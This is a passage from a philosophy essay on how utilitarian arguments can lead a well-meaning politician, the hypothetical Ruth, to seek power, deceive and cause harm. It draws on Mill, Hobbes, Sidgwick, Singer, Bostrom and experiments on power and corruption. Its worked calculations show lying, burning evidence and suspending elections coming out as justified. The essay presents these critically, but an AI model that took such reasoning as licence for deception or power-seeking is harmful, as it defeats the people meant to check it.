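The classic account of how a means becomes an end comes from the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only possible evidence for this is what people desire. But people also desire other things for their own sake, such as virtue, so he had to explain how those desires were consistent with his claim.

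Mill compares virtue with money. If coins bought nothing, nobody would want them more than a heap of shiny pebbles. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and they keep wanting more even as their desire for what it could buy fades. Mill explains this by association. Money has so often brought us what we wanted that having it becomes pleasant in itself, and failing to get it becomes painful. We first wanted money as a means to happiness, but we come to think of having it as part of happiness.

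Mill says the same of power and fame, except that both also give some immediate pleasure. He thinks their strongest attraction is still the "immense aid" they give to our other wishes, and that in some people the love of them outgrows every other desire. If he is right, the theorems on instrumental convergence suggest that power is unusually likely to become an end, because people will associate a means that helps with almost any goal with almost everything they have ever wanted.

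Ruth's plan makes the change even more likely. A nurse sees her patients recover, which keeps her committed to her original aim. Ruth has put off helping patients for twenty years, while each promotion brings her congratulations, a larger staff and people who return her calls.

Mill also says that we often start doing something because we desire the result, and continue out of habit after the desire has gone. Sometimes, he says, we desire a thing "only because we will it". After twenty years Ruth might compete for every vacant post out of habit, without enjoying office or thinking about the sick. She would not be seeking power for its own sake, since she would not value it, but her patients would be no better off than if she were.

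He counts the pleasure of holding office like any other pleasure, and he thinks a utilitarian can approve of the love of power until it does more harm than good. But he worries that the love of money, power or fame often makes people "noxious" to those around them, whereas the love of virtue makes them a blessing. If Ruth comes to enjoy her ministry and still runs good clinics, nobody is harmed. The harm begins when her career conflicts with her patients' interests, for instance when a better successor appears.

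The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this chapter in *Hedonism*, part of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He found a "naked and glaring contradiction" between Mill's admission that people desire money for itself and his argument that pleasure is the only thing they desire. Mill had already answered that money has become a part of happiness, but it is hard to see how coins could be part of a feeling. This damages Mill's proof that happiness is the only good, but not his account of how people come to desire a means for itself, which needs only the admission that they desire money that way. The weakness of that account is that Mill relied on observing himself and other people, which may persuade us that the change happens but can't show how often.

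### Security

Thomas Hobbes noticed the same restlessness two centuries earlier and explained it differently. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter XI of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributes to everyone a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He says people seek more power because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, and not always because they hope for greater pleasure or can't be content with moderate power. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

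On this account, Ruth could keep accumulating power indefinitely while still wanting it only as a means. She needs the ministry to build clinics, the donors to keep the ministry, and the newspaper to keep the donors. Her rivals are making the same calculation, and each gain in her security reduces theirs. Hobbes says that a competitor for riches or command gets his way by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other. Pratto, Lee and colleagues (2011) propose a similar modern theory, in which people need power to survive and the ordinary motives that serve their basic needs drive them to seek it. Ruth's own needs were met long ago, but she now seeks power to meet everyone else's.

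Mill's and Hobbes's explanations predict different behavior from Ruth once her position is safe. Suppose the prime minister could guarantee her post for ten years. If she had been gathering power only to protect her position, she should now stop and start building clinics. If she had come to love power, she would start to want the prime minister's job. The test is imperfect, because a sincere altruist might also want the job, thinking she could do more good in it. Hobbes also doubted that security brings contentment. When kings have made themselves safe, he says, a new desire follows, in some for fame from conquest, in others for pleasure or flattery.

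Hobbes also remarks that people who think highly of their own wisdom in government are inclined to be ambitious, because nobody honours that wisdom unless they hold public office. This fits Ruth even better, since her sixth premise is that she will use power well. She treats that premise as a reason to seek office, but if Hobbes is right, thinking so well of her own judgment would make her want office anyway.

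### Self-deception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that such confidence deserves very little trust. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally better than the current rulers, and to exploit power once they have it. This requires no planning, because ancestors who felt righteous while seeking power and exploited it after gaining it would have left more descendants, and we would have inherited both tendencies.

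If this is true, people will tend to feel that seizing power is right whether or not it would help anyone else, so the feeling is weak evidence that it would. A person cannot easily correct for this bias by looking inward, because a biased judgment feels like simply seeing the facts. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

His remedy is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He deliberately chose wording that sounds paradoxical. If the rule applied only when seizing power *seemed* beneficial, people would answer that in their own case it really was. He regards the rule as consequentialist reasoning about how to reason, because humans who let the end justify the means bring about terrible results and so should not think that way. He would not impose the same rule on a well-designed artificial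 intelligence, since he thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a human adaptation that there is no reason to expect in a machine.

Under this rule, Ruth may still stand for election, publish her newspaper and ask donors for money, but she may not forge ballots to keep out the man who would close the hospitals, even if she is sure she is right about the hospitals.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, offer a more general theory of why such sincerity might be useful. Liars who know they are lying may look nervous, have to keep two versions of events in mind, and face harsher punishment if caught. People who believe their own story avoid these problems, so self-deception may have evolved because it helps us deceive others. On this theory, Conrad runs these risks as long as he remembers why he wants office. He will give better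 speeches about suffering once he believes them, and after enough speeches he may sincerely think his motives are the same as Ruth's.

Evolutionary stories like these are hard to test. Nobody can observe the ancestors, and it is easy to tell the opposite story, in which groups killed or expelled would-be tyrants and those who grabbed power left fewer children. Yudkowsky first writes that humans "may" have evolved this way. He later drops the qualifier and calls the tendency to be corrupted by power a biological adaptation, but he gives no data. Psychologists can test whether people today persuade others better after persuading themselves, but a positive result would not show that self-persuasion evolved for that purpose.

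Yudkowsky's rule holds even without the evolutionary story if people who cheat their way to power for everyone's benefit usually turn out to be wrong about the benefit, for whatever reason. The argument is then as strong as the historical evidence for that premise.

The desire for status may also lead altruists to deceive themselves. According to *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a post on a rationalist forum, nearly everyone wants status, and people grant it for trying to do good, before the results are known. An altruist who cares about status will play down the risks of her project to others, and perhaps to herself, because admitting them means admitting that she is probably doing less good than she appears to be. A commenter replied that since Bankman-Fried's fall, effective altruists have earned respect by worrying publicly about risk, so those who seek status are now likely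 to be too cautious. Both could be right, because whether an altruist understates or overstates risk depends on her audience. Ruth's audience is mostly party donors, who want to hear that she will win.

### What happens to people who hold power

A corrupt minister may have become corrupt in office or may have sought office because he was already corrupt. To separate these possibilities, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) assigned power at random and let people use it to earn real money.

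Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room. She could keep the standard division, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take an extra 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Leaders had either one follower or three. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 points while the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader enriched herself at the group's expense.

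| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment used 240 students, 168 of whom acted as leaders for fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the experimenters asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and about 97% chose either the standard division or the generous one. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option.

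Many leaders broke the standard they had just endorsed. Among those who had not called the selfish choice responsible, 47% of leaders with little power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. The estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39% for leaders who gained power, but stayed at about 14% for the others. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but power increased their selfishness as much as anyone's. Power increased selfishness more in leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. Mead (2018) built on that result, proposing that power corrupts by making people feel entitled, especially those with high testosterone.

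Because the experimenters assigned power at random, it must have caused the difference, but it could have done so without changing leaders' values. The fourth option tripled what a leader could take, so the big jump at the end may show only that more people give in to a larger temptation. Adding followers did not increase the leader's gain, but it spread the same loss over three people, and Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each.

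The leaders were also taking money. They had no opportunity to buy more power or give any up, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they had begun to want power for itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested this more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They compared what their subjects would sacrifice to keep control of a decision with what that control was worth to them in money, and found that most subjects valued control for more than its benefits. This supports Mill's remark that power gives some pleasure of its own. But liking to make one's own decisions is very different from Conrad's liking for being obeyed, and the researchers did not follow their subjects over years to see whether their liking for control grew.

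*I Am My (High-Power) Role* (Joshi and Fast, 2013) reports three experiments in which people identified more with a role when it gave them power, and were more inclined to think and behave as the role required. If the same is true of ministers, Ruth will gradually stop thinking of herself as someone who relieves suffering and happens to hold a ministry. Stepping aside would then feel like losing part of herself, even if she had never enjoyed giving orders.

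### Conflicting results

Other research gives Ruth more reason for hope. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. It found that the effect of feeling powerful depended on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of herself. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and people with a strong one less so. It seemed to do this by making the first group less aware of the moral side of a situation and the second group more aware of it. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) defends a popular version of this view and quotes Michelle Obama saying that being president reveals who you are.

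This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders. But the two studies measured different traits, since a person can score well on honesty without making morality central to her self-image. They also differed in the kind of power involved. DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of their own power, whereas the Swiss leaders had actual followers who lost real money. Bendahan and colleagues complain that many experiments only ask people to imagine or remember having power, with little at stake, and that subjects may guess what the experimenter expects. But their own subjects were business students at one Swiss university, playing a game in which nobody could punish them.

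Why people want power may also affect how they use it. Magee and Langner (2008) distinguished people who want power for their own benefit from people who want it to help others. In one study, subjects played President Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Joe Magee's research on leadership is featured* (2016), those who most wanted to control or impress others for their own benefit were the most likely to escalate the conflict and the least likely to deliberate. In a second study, about health care, people who wanted power to help others tended to make decisions that benefited others. In a result similar to the first study's, *Giving or Taking* found that, among 62 students, those with a stronger power motive, measured nine months earlier, tended to maximise their own profit when they divided money.

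Ruth has the helpful kind of motive, but in the health-care study that motive also went with feeling less need to deliberate. A minister who wants power for other people's sake may therefore be quick to decide for them, which is how a naive act utilitarian goes wrong. These studies are also correlational and measured motives only once, so they can't show whether a person who starts with Ruth's motive ends up with Conrad's.

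Power over other people may be more dangerous than control over one's own life. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* links the first to exploitative and aggressive behaviour in high positions, and finds that the second has no such effect. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* argues that too little power can also make people dishonest, based on evidence that people with less of it tell more lies to promote themselves. Ruth may have lied most freely at the bottom of her party, before she held any office that could corrupt her.

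Psychologists still commonly conclude that people who feel powerful behave selfishly, but in *Power corrupts (or does it?)* (2020), Foulk, Chighizola and Chen review the conditions on which this depends. In *Interpersonal Power* (2013), Sturm and Antonakis also conclude that the effects are not always bad and may depend on the individual. Ruth has no reliable way to find out in advance how power would affect her. The honest students in Switzerland would presumably have predicted that they would keep to their own standard.

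### Who finds the argument attractive

People choose whether to pursue political careers, and some may find Ruth's argument convincing because of traits they had before they heard it. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) asked students to judge dilemmas in which the only way to save several people is to kill one, such as by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. The students also completed personality questionnaires. Those who more often approved of the killing scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and a sense that life is meaningless. These scores measured ordinary differences among students and were not diagnoses.

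A student may approve of pushing the man because she cares so much about the people on the track that she overcomes her horror of killing, or because she feels little horror in the first place. She gives the same answer either way, so the dilemmas can't distinguish the two reasons. They also don't test most of what utilitarianism requires of people, since a student who would push the man may be unwilling to give any money to strangers.

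*Beyond sacrificial harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) measured two attitudes separately with a nine-statement questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Some statements concern impartial beneficence, or caring equally about everyone. One is that we should feel obliged to give a spare kidney to someone who needs it. Others concern instrumental harm, or accepting harm to some people for the greater good. One of these is that a short period of political oppression is justified if it is the only way to secure a people's happiness.

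In the general public, acceptance of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence were largely independent. People who accepted instrumental harm scored higher on psychopathic traits and lower on concern for others' suffering. People who endorsed impartial beneficence showed more of that concern, identified more with humanity as a whole, and were more religious. So the unattractive traits that Bartels and Pizarro found are associated with a willingness to harm, not with caring about strangers as much as neighbours.

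Ruth's third premise depends on impartial beneficence and her fourth on accepting instrumental harm. Most people who strongly hold one of these attitudes aren't especially inclined to hold the other, but Kahane and colleagues found that the two were closely associated among moral philosophers, probably because philosophers see both as consequences of one theory. Someone with no psychopathic traits could therefore reach Ruth's fourth premise by reasoning from the third. Someone else could start out untroubled by causing harm and later adopt the language of impartial concern because it makes the harm sound respectable.

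It is hard to tell these two people apart with a questionnaire, and their answers may not predict what either would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave people what they believed was a real choice between shocking one mouse and letting five others receive the shock. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. The gap between agreeing that temporary oppression can be justified and ordering it is even wider, and a candidate who knew that voters were reading the answers could easily disagree, whatever they believed.

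## How the argument permits deception

Ruth wants to be health minister and needs the votes of her party's delegates. They will support her only if she promises never to run for party leader, because they don't want a newspaper owner to lead the government. She intends to run, since a prime minister can relieve more suffering than a health minister, but she will lose their votes if she tells them so.

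Under her first premise she should give whichever answer has the higher expected value, and under her fourth she may not rule out lying in advance. An act utilitarian counts the harm a lie does to the people it misleads, and the trust it destroys if they find out, but gives no weight to dishonesty in itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that lying would gain 100 units of good, misleading the delegates would do 10 units of harm, and exposure would do 1,000. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the lie's expected value is 100 − 10 − 200 = −110 units, and she should tell the truth.

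But suppose she can burn the letters in which she discussed her plans, which would cut the chance of exposure to 2%. The lie is then worth 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 units, so she should burn the letters and lie. Destroying the evidence makes the lie right on her calculation, though most people would think it made her conduct worse.

### Sidgwick on secrecy

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, accepts that secrecy can make an act right, although he calls this paradoxical. He starts with a lie that an openly accepted rule could allow. A voter answers falsely when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. If such lies teach people to distrust what voters say about their votes, they help keep the ballot secret.

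In other cases the agent thinks her act does good only because most people don't act the same way. Sidgwick compares her to a single traveller crossing a bridge that would collapse under an army. He also gives the example of celibacy, which would end humanity if everybody chose it. We let anyone stay single because we trust other people's desire to marry, and that desire survives when everyone knows that celibacy is permissible. The feeling against lying would not survive if everyone thought lying was permissible, because it depends on the belief that lying is wrong. A utilitarian who makes a private exception for her own lies therefore relies on other people to hold a belief about lying that she does not share.

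Sidgwick concluded that secrecy could matter in four ways. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) and give an example of each.

| What may be right, according to Sidgwick | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing and privately recommending what one should not advocate openly | A philosopher publicly asks people to give 10% of their income to the poor, because a higher figure would put them off, but tells one dedicated donor to give far more |
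| Teaching one group what one should not teach another | An officer trains a chosen few to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely |
| Doing in relative secrecy what one should not do openly | A general spares a deserter with two small children from life imprisonment and has the records destroyed |
| Doing in perfect secrecy what one should not recommend even in private | A surgeon who could operate successfully on a patient kills him instead, so that his organs can save four others |

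Sidgwick then applied the same reasoning to his own conclusion, writing that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Esoteric morality means acting on moral principles that one believes should be kept from the public. Cholbi's *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020) defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

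Sidgwick thought the doctrine would rarely apply, because a conscientious person could seldom be sure that breaking a useful rule would not weaken it. He also saw good utilitarian reasons for the ordinary view that secrecy can't make a bad act right. Public disapproval can't restrain wrongdoing that nobody knows about, and people who conceal what they do lose the habit of telling the truth. He added that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie in this way, because nobody could expect others to be more truthful than himself.

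### Why it matters more for someone seeking power

Ruth's lie gives her control over other people by misleading the delegates who could have refused it, whereas a man who lies about why he missed a dinner probably does no more than spare his host's feelings. The delegates wanted her promise as a check on what a newspaper owner might do in government. She removes that check because she trusts her sixth premise, that she will use power well, but the delegates were unsure of that premise.

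Office also makes secrets easier to keep. A minister can classify documents and promote discreet officials, and Ruth can decide what her newspaper prints. As exposure becomes less likely, more lies pass her test. Exposure would also do more damage, because more people now depend on her word, but a naive act utilitarian doesn't count lost trust. Once she has lied, she needs to guard the secret for as long as anyone could uncover it, and she may refuse to hand over the ministry partly because her successor would read the files.

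Her position also makes it harder to meet Sidgwick's condition that the lie should not weaken general morality, because junior politicians learn from ministers what they can get away with. Sidgwick noticed that when one section of society relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience and not for the public good. Politicians who agree among themselves that campaign promises aren't binding would fit his description.

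He even allowed that people might be right to condemn a right act. Rebellions are sometimes necessary, he observed, but societies have to resist them and punish the leaders of those that fail, or people would rebel without good cause. To deter such people, the public must think of rebels as wicked, not just as having misjudged their chances. So a court could be right to imprison an act utilitarian who was right to seize power. If Ruth accepts this, she will not take public outrage as evidence that she made a mistake.

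### Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, excerpted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer describes the image as one of officials who teach simple moral rules to the people they govern but secretly break those rules whenever they think that would be best.

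Singer agrees that the officials' belief in their own superiority is objectionable, but says that esoteric morality doesn't depend on it. This answers only part of the objection. Even if Ruth thinks the delegates are as intelligent as she is, she still lets her own judgment settle a question that was theirs to decide. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take Williams's main complaint to be that the officials can't consult the people they are manipulating. Because the officials discuss policy only with one another, they easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. Ruth doesn't discuss her plan with anybody, so she has even less protection against this mistake.

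### The publicity requirement

Some philosophers reject esoteric morality because they think moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. People must be able to acknowledge the rules openly, teach them to children, and use them to justify their conduct to others. Brad Hooker defends this publicity requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He says it is now most often associated with John Rawls, who traced it through Kurt Baier to Kant.

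Ruth's rule is that candidates may lie about their plans whenever they expect the lie to do more good than harm. If the delegates knew that candidates followed this rule, they would stop relying on candidates' promises, and her lie would no longer work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpretations of Kant's publicity requirement range from people merely knowing about a policy to debating it. Ruth's rule fails even if publicity only requires that people know about it. The requirement still allows some secrets. A country can openly accept a rule that generals may hide troop movements, and everyone can accept Sidgwick's rule about secret ballots.

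De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Rawls's condition settles the matter by definition. Sidgwick had asked what an individual ought to do. If we define ethics as the standard a society should adopt, we can no longer ask whether an individual might be justified in doing something that has good results only if it stays secret. They argue that this is a real moral question and that answering it takes a moral argument.

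The argument does require consistency. Anyone who acts in secret must be willing to let others do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including similar secrecy. Ruth can pass this test by accepting that a rival may secretly lie to her if he sincerely thinks he would make a better prime minister. The delegates would gain nothing from her consistency, since both candidates would then be lying to them.

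### What each side concedes

As a rule consequentialist, Hooker condemns Sidgwick's kind of deception even when it would maximise the good, but he allows people to break the usual rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception against him. They imagine an army whose soldiers can follow only a very simple order to stand their ground, except for one genius who can tell when resistance is futile. When his platoon comes under hopeless attack, he flees, and a television reporter asks him why. If he tells the truth, other soldiers will start deciding for themselves when to flee, and the country will lose the war. He has to lie about his reasons to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's own theory seems to permit esoteric morality in an emergency. Ruth could appeal to the same exception if her rival planned to close the hospitals.

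De Lazari-Radek and Singer still think consequentialists should avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances. They argue that societies work better when people share a public moral code and trust each other to follow it, that open discussion exposes bad policies, and that elites easily convince themselves they deserve their privileges. They add that moral education has to be public, because the alternative is to bring up a select group of children in secret. They also agree with Hooker that trying to maximise the good is not always the best way to make decisions, and they think readers are right to feel reluctant to accept their conclusion, because it is good for the public to resist it.

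In his 2010 reply, Hooker grants that standard act consequentialism has the implications Sidgwick described. The theory evaluates blaming and punishing by their consequences, like any other acts, so it may be best to punish someone for doing what was best. He and his opponents disagree about whether principles unsuitable for public acceptance can determine what is right.

Hooker (2016) gives a fuller argument in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had accepted that nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules. Hooker thinks that wrongness and blame are closely connected, so if those rules determine whom we should blame, they probably also determine which acts are wrong. He concedes that the argument fails if "wrong" means "what we have decisive reason not to do", but he thinks it can't mean that, because someone who picks the sorbet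 she likes less acts against decisive reasons without doing anything immoral. He also concedes that holding everyone to the same rules is less plausible in a world where one person is far more intelligent than everyone else.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, answer that choosing the worse sorbet is wrong, though only very slightly, because it reduces pleasure in the world. They drop their earlier claim that we should always reproach ourselves when we have acted wrongly, because Hooker convinced them that it was inconsistent, since guilt does no good to a paralysed man on his deathbed. They still defend esoteric morality, because people differ in intelligence and it isn't obvious to them that Sidgwick was mistaken to let some people practise it occasionally.

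Their position is consistent, but few people would say that choosing the wrong dessert is immoral. The position also gives Ruth little guidance, because she would have to decide for herself whether she is one of the few whose judgment is good enough, and she could do that no better than she could check her sixth premise.

### When people know she would lie

Suppose the delegates learn how Ruth reasons. Before she speaks, they think there is a 60% chance that she means to stay out of the leadership race. If they were certain that she never lied, her promise would raise this to 100%. But if they think she would make the same promise 90% of the time when she meant to break it, her promise raises it only to:

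0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%

The same figure applies if she is telling the truth. If the delegates won't support a candidate unless they are at least 80% sure she is telling the truth, she will lose the ministry even though she intends to keep her promise. Assuring them that she means it this time won't help, because she would say the same if she were lying. Bankman-Fried's customers would have faced the same difficulty if they had known what Ellison later told the court about his attitude to lying.

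Singer's sincerity has also been questioned. After a debate in which Singer recommended giving roughly 10% of one's income, the economist Bryan Caplan wondered what had become of his earlier, much more demanding view. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan cites the 2010 defence of esoteric morality and concludes that it is "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. Walker asked Singer whether the 10% figure was an example of esoteric morality, and joked that Singer could wink if he meant the opposite of his answer.

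Singer said it was, provided a lower target does raise more money, but that he would tell anyone who questioned the figure that giving more would be better. He added that he hadn't endorsed the 10% guideline for some years, and that the scale in his book rises to a third of income for high earners. This is a mild case, since Singer published his views on secrecy and explains his reasons to anyone who asks. But Caplan knew that Singer thought such concealment could be right, so he could reasonably wonder whether Singer believed his own public advice.

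Walker also asked whether trust would collapse if everyone became a consequentialist. Singer thought it might decline at first but would recover once nearly everyone was a utilitarian. A stranger might then break a promise to meet you at noon, but only to do something more useful, and you would want him to. This works when both people agree about what is more useful. If two utilitarians each sincerely believe they would make the better prime minister, each may have reason to lie to the other, and neither can learn much from what the other says. People like Conrad would also claim to be utilitarians if that made others trust them.

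### A refutation or a reason to be honest

Lost credibility is a consequence, so act utilitarians already have to take it into account. If Ruth needs people to believe her, she has a strong reason not to lie. This makes her naive way of deciding look foolish, but it doesn't show that her criterion of rightness is false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Derek Parfit's point that a theory may be the best one even if it implies that people should believe a different one. A critic could use the credibility problem to refute act utilitarianism only by adding the publicity requirement, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject.

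However, Ruth benefits when the delegates *think* she wouldn't lie, and being honest is only one way to make them think so. It is probably the best way for a new candidate whom rivals and journalists are watching closely, but a minister who controls the files may have easier ways.

She could instead become someone who won't lie to voters even when she expects a lie to do good. If people could see this, they would have reason to believe her promises. She would sometimes tell a harmful truth, and so act wrongly by her own criterion, but a utilitarian can accept this if honesty does more good over a lifetime. Explaining this to voters would be awkward, though. If she tells them she is an act utilitarian, they may draw the same conclusion about her that Caplan drew about Singer. If she hides her ethics so that they will trust her, she is already practising esoteric morality, even if she has not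 lied about her plans.

None of this gives the delegates a complaint if they never discover the lie. A hedonist such as Sidgwick, who thinks that only conscious experiences have final value, has to say that an undetected lie doesn't harm them unless it makes their experiences worse. Utilitarians who value the satisfaction of preferences can say that a lie may harm people even if it doesn't affect their experiences. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give the example of people who want their friends' honest opinion of their work. If the friends flatter them instead, their lives go less well in that respect, even if they never learn the truth. The delegates presumably want candidates to be honest with them too, so on this view Ruth wrongs them a little even if she is never caught. But she would still weigh their preference against her patients' suffering, and she would lie if she expected to help enough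 patients.

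## How the argument permits harm for future benefit

As long as Ruth is thinking about patients, the harm she can justify has a limit. If the best health policy would save 50,000 lives, she can't defend it on utilitarian grounds if it also causes more than 50,000 deaths. But an act utilitarian counts everyone who will ever live, and if Ruth thinks she can affect whether humanity survives at all, the limit nearly disappears.

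### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes 10¹³ stars with 10¹⁰ people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, about three billion seconds, then each second of delay in settling these stars prevents more than ten trillion lives. He considers this estimate cautious because computers powered by the stars might support far more minds than planets could.

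Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make technology safer, even though the argument seems to favour speeding it up. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance that humanity ever reaches them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion). He therefore thinks utilitarians can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk", meaning the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential.

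His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* reaches a similar conclusion without leaving Earth. If the planet supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose an act raises the chance of that future by one in a billion. Its expected value is:

10¹⁶ × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 lives

Now suppose Ruth has become prime minister and fears that someone will engineer a virus that kills everyone. She thinks she could make this slightly less likely by suspending elections and imprisoning her opponents, and she expects 10,000 people to die in the resulting unrest. If her measures raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion, they save a thousand times as many lives in expectation as are lost in the unrest. At one in a trillion, the expected lives saved would equal the expected deaths.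 At one in a million, her measures would save ten billion lives in expectation, which is more people than are now alive. On these figures, she can justify almost any harm that doesn't make humanity's survival less likely.

The result depends on counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. Some utilitarians count only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom says that for them, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he was writing. A one-in-a-billion improvement in humanity's chance of survival would save 240 years of life in expectation, the equivalent of six people, and Ruth's 10,000 deaths would be indefensible. But he adds that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies for billions of years. If the chance of this is even 1%, the stakes may be enormous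 for these utilitarians too.

The figure of 10¹⁶ also assumes that humanity will last for a billion years if it survives its present dangers. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. Later dangers could greatly reduce the figure. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to last about a thousand centuries, not ten million. With a billion people in each century, there would be 10¹² future lives. Ruth's one-in-a-billion improvement would then be worth only a thousand lives, a tenth of the number lost to achieve it.

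### A benefit nobody can observe

Ruth could still justify her plan by raising her estimate of the improvement from one in a billion to one in ten million, and nobody could show that she was wrong. When she opens a clinic, she can count the patients who recover and compare them with patients elsewhere. But suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving without her crackdown and an 80.0000001% chance with it. We would expect it to survive in either case, and nobody can rerun history a billion times to look for the one extra survival.

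Ruth has to cause deaths that will be in the newspapers within a week, for a benefit that nobody will ever be able to confirm. Her opponents can reason the same way. If they think a dictator makes extinction more likely by one in a billion, they can claim that assassinating her would save ten million lives in expectation. Neither side has evidence that could persuade the other.

The benefits of some attempts to protect the distant future can be checked. Astronomers can count the large asteroids whose orbits cross Earth's and work out whether any will hit us. Their telescopes also do no harm, so a mistake would cost only money. The danger comes from combining a serious harm with a benefit that can't be checked.

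### Singer's warning

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", because in the next few centuries humanity will face its greatest dangers and, if it survives them, may spread through the galaxy. Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, thinks this could be true but warns that believing it can make present problems look tiny and almost any means of ensuring survival look justified. He writes that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a thousand-year Reich was reason enough to exterminate and enslave people. Singer doesn't suggest that anyone who now believes in the hinge of history would countenance atrocities, but he notes that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise its people in his name either.

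Singer therefore recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people alive now or in the near future. He says that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the distant future as almost anything else, and will have done good even if we aren't at a turning point. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, supports this view, suggesting that people in juster societies with better values may be more able and willing to deal with future crises.

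Several readers disagreed when the column appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty would reduce the risk of extinction as much as work aimed directly at that risk. If this reader is right, Singer's advice is hard for a utilitarian to follow, because by Bostrom's figures even a tiny loss in the chance of survival outweighs everything schools and clinics achieve.

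Another reader pointed out that a dangerous view may still be true. If the danger comes from spreading it, the right response may be to be careful about how and where to discuss it, which is close to the esoteric morality that Singer himself defends. The same reader complained that Singer compared concern for the distant future only with murderous ideologies, and not with earlier efforts to extend moral concern to people others had ignored.

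A third reader argued that Singer's warning proves too much. When he began writing about the billions of animals that suffer on farms, someone could have warned him that people might use such a large evil to justify genocide. This reader also thought communism and Nazism were false and lacked compassion, and had never seen a prominent researcher on existential risk publicly recommend violence. But Singer had already accepted that current believers were peaceful. He worried about what later followers might do, especially if they had an army.

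Another participant in the discussion replied that a theory of rights rules out atrocities on principle, while an act utilitarian rejects them only because she expects them to turn out badly. The answer was that rich countries also took part in an atrocity when they failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, so principles against committing atrocities aren't enough. A defender of rights can add a duty to prevent atrocities, provided it never requires committing one.

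William MacAskill (2020), a leading defender of concern for the distant future, rejects Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history. He argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that any given period is very unlikely to be the most important one, and that the evidence for ours is too weak to overcome this. He adds that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably continue to grow. If he is right, Ruth has less reason to treat her years in office as a unique emergency. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Parfit's claim, because extinction this year would prevent 10¹⁶ lives even if people in some later century would have had more influence than we do.

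### Trotsky and Dewey

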